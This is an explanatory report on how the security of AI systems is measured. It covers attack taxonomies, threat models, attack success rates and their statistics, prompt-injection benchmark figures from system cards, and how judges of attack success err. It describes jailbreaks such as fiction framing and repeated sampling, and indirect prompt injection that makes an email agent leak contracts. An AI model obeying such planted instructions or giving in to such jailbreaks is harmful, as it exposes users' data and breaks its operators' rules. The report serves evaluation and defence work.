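# Measuring the security of AI systems: indicators, test methods, tools, platforms and their unsolved problems

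## What is being measured when AI security is measured?

AI security is the protection of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access secrets, such as users' data or the model itself. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system or steered it away from what its owner intends. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Engineers have long applied these three properties to ordinary computers. AI systems raise extra problems because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker can therefore manipulate the examples a system learns from, or the text and images it receives once it is running.

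Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how well a given system withstands such attacks. This cannot be measured directly, so testers attack the system under set conditions, count the outcomes, and treat the count as a sign of how secure the system is. A defined quantity used this way is called an indicator.

### The attacks

The US standards body NIST keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the edition of March 2025, classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They keep predictive systems, which sort or forecast, apart from generative ones, which produce text or images. The main attacks, in everyday terms, are these:

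| Attack | Example | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | Someone slightly alters a stop sign, and a car's camera system takes it for a speed limit sign | Integrity |
| Jailbreak | A user dresses up a forbidden question as fiction, and the chatbot answers it | The provider's rules on use |
| Prompt injection | A web page hides an instruction to praise one product, and an assistant that reads the page obeys | Integrity here; in other cases confidentiality or availability |
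| Poisoning | A spammer slips junk mail marked "wanted" into the data from which a spam filter learns | Integrity or availability |
| Data leakage | A stranger coaxes a chatbot into repeating a phone number from its training data | Confidentiality |
| Model theft | A competitor sends a paid service masses of questions and trains a copy on the answers | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Someone floods a service with requests that take very long to process, and other users cannot get through | Availability |

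One attack can do several kinds of damage. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection through planted content separately under availability, integrity and privacy, their heading for breaches of confidentiality. An assistant that never leaks a file might still stop working whenever it reads a hostile page, so a tester who reports that a system resists prompt injection has to say which damage the test looked for.

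Jailbreaks fit the three properties badly. A user who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has not necessarily stolen or broken anything. The 2025 edition puts this in a separate class, misuse violations, though jailbreaks can also count as integrity violations if following the provider's rules is part of what the system is meant to do. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" even when the attack comes from the user, and "indirect prompt injection" when a third party has hidden the instructions.

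Agents are models that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The 2025 edition gave them less than a page and no heading in its index of attacks. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and the countermeasures, and it adds a separate index for agents beside the general one. NIST now writes "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI. Indexes help with measurement because each attack in the 2025 index has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, so two laboratories can establish that they tested the same thing.

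The shift to agents also changes what a tester looks at. A successful attack on a chatbot produces a bad answer, which somebody has to read and judge. An attack on an agent may send a message or delete a file, which leaves traces a tester can check. But every tool that brings in outside content gives hostile text another way to reach the model.

### Accidents and hacking ability

Missing a stop sign in heavy snow is a safety problem for a self-driving car, but missing it because somebody altered the sign is a security problem, though the crash may look the same. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, from their catalogue. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, likewise covers only risks that involve malicious intent, and excludes safety,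 reliability and bias.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters because they call for different measurements. A tester can measure accidents by sampling ordinary use and counting what goes wrong. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests will rarely appear in that sample, but an attacker who has found the request that triggers it can send that request repeatedly.

Definitions of AI security differ in what they cover. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) from TC 260, China's national committee for information security standards, defines AI security to include accidents as well as attacks, and adds robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy to the three classic properties. Language may be part of the reason, since the paper's translator notes that one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security". NIST's own documents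 also differ. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups misuse with malfunction and unintended actions, separately from cyberattacks on AI systems, while NIST's attack catalogue lists misuse among the attacks. Anyone comparing two "AI security" scores should first check that both concern attackers.

A model's ability to hack other systems is a separate quantity, and it received most of Washington's official attention in 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework was complete, that participation was voluntary for companies, and that the tests measure frontier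 models' offensive capabilities. Outsiders cannot examine the method, which the White House had no plans to publish (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*) and which was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

A high score on a test of hacking skill shows what the model could do to others, but does not show whether an outsider can hijack the model, copy it or make it leak information. A small model that cannot hack anything may still give a stranger access to a mailbox if the request is worded the right way. Hacking skill can make a security failure more harmful, because anyone who jailbreaks a skilled model can use its skills, but it does not measure how likely the failure is.

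### Naming the attacker

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. The same system can do well against a curious customer who spends an afternoon on it and badly against a team that has a copy of the model, and both results can be correct.

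Suppose a company wants to give its staff an email assistant, an agent that reads incoming mail, summarises it and can send replies. The company is worried about an outsider who wants to get hold of its contracts. He can email employees but has no account on the company's systems. He knows which product the company uses but not how it is set up, and he is willing to spend a week on the attack and send a few hundred messages. If the company were worried about a dishonest employee instead, it would need a different test, because that attacker would have more access.

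### From requirement to assessment

Once the company has specified the attacker, it can write down the requirement that someone who can only send email must not be able to make the assistant send company documents to an outside address. Testing this requirement takes a measurable indicator. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. It is a proxy for the target quantity, which is how often this kind of attacker would succeed against the assistant in real use. Nobody can observe the target quantity directly.

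The test method is the procedure that produces the number. A tester might set up an invented mailbox containing a contract with a unique marker, plant a hostile instruction in one incoming message, and ask the assistant to do something ordinary, such as summarize the day's mail. A judge then decides whether the attack worked. Here, the judge can be a simple rule that searches the outgoing mail for the marker. The tester repeats this with other messages and tasks, and also runs the same tasks with no hostile message. These control runs reveal whether the assistant sends the contract to the wrong person by mistake, which would be a fault but not a successful attack.

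A tool is software that sets up the mailboxes, delivers the messages and keeps the log. A platform is a shared facility where assistants from several suppliers are tested with the same mailboxes and attacks under common rules of access, so that differences in the results come from the assistants and not from the testers. The last step is an assessment, in which a buyer, certifier or regulator formally judges whether the product meets the requirement.

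Suppose the contract leaks in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3 percent. That rate alone is not enough to decide whether the company should buy the system. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it depends so heavily on the application, and 3 percent may be tolerable for a restaurant's bookings but unacceptable for a law firm. Each step from the requirement to the percentage also introduces inaccuracy. The requirement covered any outsider with an email account, but the test used only 200 messages that one team thought of. Searching for the marker would have missed a paraphrased leak, and the invented mailbox may have been tidier than a real one. A good test report describes these steps in enough detail for readers to check them, instead of giving only a percentage.

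### How the research agenda arose

Spam filters and malware detectors were early targets of attacks on machine learning. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues date the research field itself from 2013, when what they consider the first academic paper on adversarial attacks appeared. In October 2019, TC 260 reviewed Chinese standards and found rules for iris scanners, fingerprint systems and personal data, but still no official security standards for AI itself. The committee proposed a system of standards with testing and evaluation as one of its six parts. It asked for indicators on which to base security testing, and wanted work to start with the robustness of algorithms, the trustworthiness of applications, privacy and the security of datasets.

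The Belfast review, which the British government commissioned, shows the state of research at the end of 2023. The reviewers analysed 415 of some 18,000 publications: 323 academic papers, 31 industry reports, 41 documents from standards organisations and 20 from governments. The academics relied mostly on laboratory measurements. Of their studies of vulnerabilities, 60 percent assumed a white-box attacker, 25 percent assumed an attacker who could easily interfere with training, and most dealt only with image recognition. The reviewers found no evaluation "in the wild". Industry, standards organisations and governments, whose documents practitioners are more likely to follow, relied mainly on argument and expert opinion.

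That finding deserves somewhat less weight today, because the review covers only English-language work and, for academic papers, leading conferences and journals, and it ends before agents became common. Its criticism that white-box attackers are unrealistic also does not hold for models whose parameters anyone can download. The division of labour it describes is still a problem, because combining guidance that lacks measurements with measurements that lack realistic attackers does not produce an assessment.

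The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has tried to supply a common scheme in its technical report *Security Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Technology in ICT* (2024). The report's supporters include China, Alibaba and China Mobile. It divides an evaluation into data, model and environment, and lists what to check and which methods to use for each. For the email assistant, data might cover the training data, model the language model, and environment the mail server and permissions. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but separate scores for the components may miss a weakness that lies in their combination. For example, an attack by email can succeed because the model follows instructions planted in a message and the permissions allow the document to be sent out.

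The gap that TC 260 described in 2019 was still not fully closed in 2026, when ITU began work on *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT*. This project, planned as a formal Recommendation for early 2028, starts from the observation that there is no unified standard and no clear evaluation method. ITU's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025), due in December 2027, will set indicators for agents' perception and cognition, planning, memory and action. Other bodies have moved faster on some points.

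### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

An AI email assistant has logins, servers and code libraries, which can have the same security holes as any other software. The model is the part whose security is difficult to measure.

Conventional testing works because a programmer can say in advance what the program must do. For example, a calendar must reject 31 February. If it accepts the date, the programmer finds and changes the faulty line, then reruns the test. A pass normally means the fault is gone.

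A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the assistant may ignore a planted instruction nineteen times and follow it the twentieth. A single passed test therefore proves little, and the tester has to estimate how often the assistant fails. There is also no full specification to test against. "Please forward this to Anna in accounts" may be a colleague's reasonable request or the start of a theft, depending on who wrote it, who Anna is and what the user asked the assistant to do. Nobody can list all such cases beforehand, so testers sample situations and rely on a judge to decide which outcomes were wrong.

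Repair is harder too, because the flaw is often a tendency spread through the whole model, with no faulty line to correct. Developers can make failures rarer by training the model on examples of attacks, a method called adversarial training. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues point out that this method has no mathematical guarantees and that only experiments can show whether it has worked. An attack in different words may still get through, so after a repair the tester has to look for new attacks as well as repeat the old test. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. For the company with the email assistant, the 3 percent describes one version of the product against the attacks known on the day of the test, so the company needs to measure again after the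 next update.

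## What does an attack success rate show, and when can two be compared?

The email assistant leaked data in 6 of 200 attempts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 3 percent. This rate exactly describes those attempts, but the company has to infer from it how often other attacks would succeed, as a pollster infers an electorate's views from a thousand voters.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when this inference is good enough to rank two systems or two attacks. They conclude that published comparisons often do not support the rankings drawn from them. Their examples are jailbreaks of chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning also applies to prompt injection.

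### What the rate estimates

Four choices fix the target quantity. For the email assistant they look like this:

| Choice | Question for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Does a leaked paragraph count, or only a whole contract? |
| Distribution of goals | Which documents does the attacker want, and how often each? |
| Conditions | What does he know, what can he send, and how is the assistant set up? |
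| Aggregation | Does one leak in a hundred messages count as a success, or as 1 percent? |

Chouldechova and colleagues call the first three a probabilistic threat model. Once all four are fixed, there is a true probability of success. The test estimates it by using a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals.

They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two target quantities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug is better, however large the trial. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own target quantity. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a tester could define bad behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure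 that perfectly.

### One try or many

Aggregation is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. Suppose a tester has ten attack goals and two hostile messages, and tries each message once on each goal. The first message works on four goals and the second on three others. The tester can report 35 percent (7 of 20 attempts), 40 percent (4 of 10 goals, using the better message) or 70 percent (7 of 10 goals, counting success with either message). Papers report all three kinds of figure as attack success rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both the second and the third.

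Counting a goal as achieved if any of K tries works always gives a rate at least as high as a single try. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each message has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26 percent for ten messages and 95 percent for a hundred. The attacker in the company's threat model was willing to send a few hundred.

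A 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues used different values of K for its two scores. They tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Their method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew 8 answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. The established method used 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request, but the judge then saw only one answer. Extra tries alone can raise a score, since a request with a 1 percent chance of working on each try has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues show that these two scores therefore can't establish which method is better, and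 suggest giving the established method 392 tries too, using strings from its intermediate steps.

They also reran the experiment with different settings. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20 percent under almost all of them, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the model's choice of words became more random. The two rates can behave differently because the best-of-49 rate depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If two requests in ten always work and eight never do, the success rate is 20 percent after one try and still 20 percent after 49. If each of the ten works one time in five, the one-shot rate is also 20 percent, but nearly all ten will work at least once in 49 tries. In the experiment, more randomness gave many requests that had no chance of working a small one.

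Sending a plain request many times can rival an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending the bare request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 0.31, while the best jailbreak reached 0.88 and many others stayed below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests unmodified, 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and reached 0.83. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, and each extra try gives a judge another chance to be wrong. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 score for a new attack should also report the score for 50 plain repetitions.

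### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, but real results show that this is far from true. In late 2025 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for its model Claude Opus 4.5. It included a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan for agents that use tools. Gray Swan had collected attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models, so the benchmark measures resistance to selected strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred.

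| Attempts | Reported | Same 4.7% chance on every attempt | 37% of goals impossible, 7.5% chance per attempt on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The third column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate. The result is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred, most likely because the goals differ in difficulty. Attacks achieve the easy goals early, and further successes on those goals add nothing to the count, while attacks on the hard goals keep failing. Any such variation in difficulty makes the K-attempt rate lower than the formula gives for the average chance of success.

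The last column divides the goals into just two groups, and even that little unevenness is enough to match the reported figures almost exactly. The match does not prove that 37 percent of the goals are impossible, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit three data points, and other mixtures would fit equally well. A goal reached once in ten thousand tries looks the same as an impossible one after a hundred. The attacks may also resemble one another, so that when one fails on a goal, the others tend to fail too.

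A buyer therefore cannot calculate a hundred-attempt rate from a one-attempt rate. The tester has to make the hundred attempts. A buyer also cannot predict the rate at a thousand attempts from the 63 percent at a hundred, because the rate would stop rising if the remaining goals were impossible but keep rising if they were only hard.

The attack success rate depends as much on the test conditions as on the number of attempts. In a coding test in the same system card, with an automated attacker that refined its attempts, Anthropic reported a rate for Opus 4.5 of 0.3 percent at one attempt and 10.0 percent at 200. When the model operated a computer screen, the rate after 200 attempts was zero if it reasoned at length before acting and 28.6 percent if it did not. For the browser, Anthropic reported 1.4 percent with its safeguards on, counting only attacks that the model came across, so an attack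 on a page it never opened does not lower the rate. Because these conditions differ, no single figure is the attack success rate of Opus 4.5. The spread was even wider for the next model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in coding, but a rate of 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt on a computer screen without safeguards.

### Figures from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in outside content. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with 1,804 attacks selected because they worked on several models.

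| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent.

Attack success rates from the same test are better evidence of progress than rates from different tests. In July 2026 Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent at 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Fable 5.1's 0.7 percent and Opus 4.5's 33.6 percent, both at ten attempts, come from tests with different scenarios and attacks, so the roughly fiftyfold difference does not measure improvement.

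Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when they come from a benchmark with the same name. Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent in July and 4.8 percent in September, at the same number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began testing with its blocking filters on. When a filter stops a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The rise is therefore not evidence that Opus 5 had become weaker. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card that Anthropic published for Fable 5.2 in November. Anyone comparing that card's prompt-injection figures with September's will first have to check for similar changes.

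Handing requests to an older model also makes it unclear which system a score describes. On a separate coding test, the older Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests that were sent to Fable 5.1 and received a valid response. The attack success rate was 9.26 percent, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. That rate is the relevant one for someone buying the service, because an attacker faces whichever model answers, but someone studying Fable 5.1 itself would learn almost nothing from it.

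Comparisons between developers are weaker still. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models as released to the public, with any protections included. One of those models, Qwen 3.8, was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst. Fable 5.1's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use. For a company that plans to let Fable 5.1 operate its staff's screens, the 4.1 percent is more relevant than the 1.0 percent, which is an average over a mix of tasks that Gray Swan chose.

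### How the choice of test requests changes the score

In jailbreak tests, the goals are requests the model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 of them, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large providers. In some categories, models complied with 80 to 94 percent of the requests even without a jailbreak. That could mean the models were very unsafe or the requests were harmless.

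Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult category included questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. From the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without producing anything forbidden.

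The sample answers from another model, Llama 3, show how much the attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy and replied to the other nine, in several cases only to ask what the user wanted. A judge that counts every reply as a success would report a rate of 90 percent, while one that counts only clear violations would report zero.

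A model that scores worse on adult content than on hate speech may just have been given hate speech requests that were easier to refuse. The two rates can be compared if the requests in both categories are a fair sample of what real users ask, because each rate then describes how often that kind of failure occurs in use. However, most test lists consist of requests their authors invented.

The selection of attacks can also favour one model over another. Gray Swan gathers its attacks in competitions where people tailor them to particular models, so the targeted models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than others. Anthropic now reports only models that were not targets in the competitions, which removes this bias but excludes some older models. The opposite bias arises if a developer trains a new version on the test requests, knowingly or not, because the score then improves even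 if the model does not resist attacks outside the test.

### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen test covers only a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. For 6 leaks in 200 attempts, a common method (the Wilson interval) gives 1.4 to 6.4 percent. A rival product with 10 leaks in 200 attempts would have an interval of 2.7 to 9.0 percent, and the company would have little reason to prefer either product.

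That calculation treats the 200 attempts as independent, but repeated attempts on the same goal are not. If a goal is easy, most attempts on it succeed, and the tester learns little from each additional success. The attempts are also dependent if the attacker adjusts each one to the outcome of the last. The effect is visible in the card for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic counted successes both per attempt and per scenario in the same runs. The last column below shows what the K-attempt formula would give if every attempt had the same chance of success.

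| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |

The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 elsewhere. All the models reasoned before acting and ran without the extra detectors for planted instructions. In five of the six rows, the successes fall in fewer scenarios than they would if every attempt were equally likely to succeed.

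The computer-use rows also show that the ranking of two models can depend on whether we count attempts or scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07 percent) and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18 percent), so Fable 5.1 has the lower rate per attempt. But Opus 5 failed in fewer scenarios, because all five of its failures were in one scenario and Fable 5.1's two were in different ones. Anthropic rightly treats the difference between the two rates as noise.

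The margin of error on an attack success rate is wider when the successes are bunched in a few scenarios. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, a rate of 2.64 percent. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. But the 29 successes fell in ten scenarios. Allowing for that raises the margin to about 1.6 points if the successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten, and to about 2.6 points if they were as bunched as the counts permit. A reader cannot tell which margin is right without the results for each scenario.

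A statistical rule of thumb is that m attempts per goal, with a correlation of ρ between attempts on the same goal, increase the variance of the measured success rate by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ compared with independent attempts. With 200 attempts on each of 40 goals and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 41, so the 8,000 attempts give about as much information as 196 independent ones. Testing 40 new goals would make the estimate more precise, but another thousand attempts on the original 40 would hardly help.

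The simplest remedy is to treat each goal as the unit of analysis. For the coding test, 31 of 40 scenarios gives an interval of 62 to 88 percent for Fable 5.1, and 27 of 40 gives 52 to 80 percent for Opus 5. Because both systems faced the same goals, comparing them goal by goal is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, as differences in difficulty between goals cancel out. Neither method corrects for unrepresentative goals. The intervals account only for the chance variation in random sampling, and someone wrote these 40 scenarios rather than sampling them at random from a larger set.

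### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the ASR are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. They ran their own experiments because the logged data from earlier studies were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. Their recommendations, together with the problems in the 2025 and 2026 figures, suggest that an ASR is usable only if the report gives:

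- the threat model and the exact success criterion, with examples of borderline cases;
- the source of the goals and the requests themselves, or enough of them for a reader to check that success would really be a violation;
- the version and settings of the system, the safeguards that were on, and the share of requests that any substitute model answered;
- the number of goals, the number of attempts on each, the rule for combining them, and whether attacks the model never met are in the count;
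- whether the attacker prepared on the same goals or the same system that the test then used, and how much effort went into it;
- the successes for each goal, with an interval that treats goals as the unit;
- what plain repetition achieves, if the score counts the best of several tries;
- the judge's error rates for each system and each kind of attack.

The results for each goal are the most valuable item on the list and the most often missing. Readers can use them to calculate a one-shot rate, a K-attempt rate for any K up to the number of tries, and a valid confidence interval, none of which they can calculate from a single percentage. Where publishing the attacks would help attackers, a paper can report the counts without the attack text.

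### Testing to find flaws

A security team may not want a measurement. Much of what is called red teaming, attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, is a search. If a tester finds one email that makes the assistant send out a contract, the company knows that its requirement is not met and can start on a repair. For this purpose, it does not need to know whether the email was typical, how many others failed, or how to define the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. They describe it as a kind of existence proof, which can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to include in a list of goals.

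The objection is sound, and it limits what a team can conclude from its findings. Finding twelve flaws in one product and three in another does not show that the second is safer, because the testers may have spent a month on the first and an afternoon on the second.

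## Who decides whether an attack succeeded, and how often are they wrong?

The judge used to calculate an attack success rate may be a person, a keyword rule, a language model or a check on what the system actually did. All of them make mistakes, which can make a secure system look weak or two equally secure systems look different.

### Four kinds of judge

Researchers usually treat human verdicts as the truth and test other judges against them. People notice things that simpler judges miss. In an example from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a chatbot agrees to a request for bomb-making instructions and then gives a recipe for a sauce. Human labellers marked this as a failure because the answer does not carry out the request. They followed a written criterion that depends on severity. For weapons or malware, steps towards the goal count as a success even if they would not fully work.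 A fake news story counts only if it could cause harm, so an obvious joke does not count.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and people disagree even when given instructions. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. An annotator in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) later relabelled 124 answers and gave the same verdict on 93 percent. When an automatic judge and a person disagree on a few percent of answers, the person may be wrong.

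Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run and always classify the same text the same way. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the early version, which counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal. Such a rule would count the sauce recipe as a success, along with any refusal in unfamiliar words. Rules work better when success means that an exact string appears, like the marker in the email assistant's invented contract.

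A language model acting as a judge can recognise a paraphrased leak or an unusual refusal, and it costs far less than a person. Its verdicts depend on the model used and how the tester words the instructions. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changing only the instruction template can shift a judge's resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points. Some testers instead use a classifier, a model trained only to give this kind of verdict.

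For agents, a tester can check the state of the system, for example whether a file was sent. The check is easy to run, but someone first has to build the test environment and decide which changes count. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes such a check in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. If the attacker wants a set of emails forwarded and the agent leaves one out, the attack counts as failed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on exact checks of this kind, which miss real successes and so understate the attack success rate.

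State checks can also overstate the attack success rate. Agent Security Bench counted any use of an attacker's tool as a success, although it had forced those tools into the agent's selection. When *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) let the agent choose its own tools, the rate fell from about 70 percent to 9.25 percent. *LivePI* (2026) combines two kinds of judge by giving a language model the full log of the agent's actions and evidence from the system's state. This judge can recognise a partial success, but it can still make the mistakes that language models make.

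### How a judge's errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If a is the true success rate, a fraction a of the attempts are real successes, and the judge counts TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of those. On average, the measured rate is therefore

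ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still favour one of them. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right on 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent. The following error rates produce that result:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured ASR |
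|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

Such differences between systems occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False positives matter most when the system is very secure. If no attack works, the measured success rate equals the judge's false-positive rate. The error grows when a goal counts as achieved if any one of many tries is judged a success. With a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and independent errors, a judge would report a success on 39 percent of goals after a hundred tries each, even if every attack failed.

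### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. For both systems above, the correction gives 0.30 / 0.60, which is the true 50 percent.

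The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If they differ by 0.1, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. The error rates are themselves estimates from a human-labelled sample, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

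[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled. Suppose the true rate is 50 percent and people have labelled 100 of each. With the judge's rates for system B, 0.90 and 0.30, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, however many answers the judge scores. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 69 points, which is too wide for the corrected figure to be useful.

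Low success rates are hard to measure accurately, even with a good judge. Suppose a language model had judged the 200 attempts on the email assistant and reported the 3 percent success rate. Suppose also that it catches 90 percent of real leaks and wrongly flagged two outcomes in a sample of 100 harmless ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a success rate of 1.1 percent. But two errors in 100 are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.6 to 7 percent, so the true success rate could be between zero and 2.7 percent, even before allowing for the small number of attempts. To show that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, the judge would have to classify about 3,000 labelled failures without a mistake.

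When successes are rare, it is easier to have a person read every answer the judge flagged, which for the email assistant means six messages. This review removes the false alarms, so the tester only has to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

### One scanner, two sets of judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in garak, an open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the answers. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored the same responses both with garak's own judges (82 percent of which are rules) and with a language model, Grok-4.1.

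The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they differed on more than half, and in one, called Misleading, on 97 percent. For those categories, the score reflects the judge more than the model under test.

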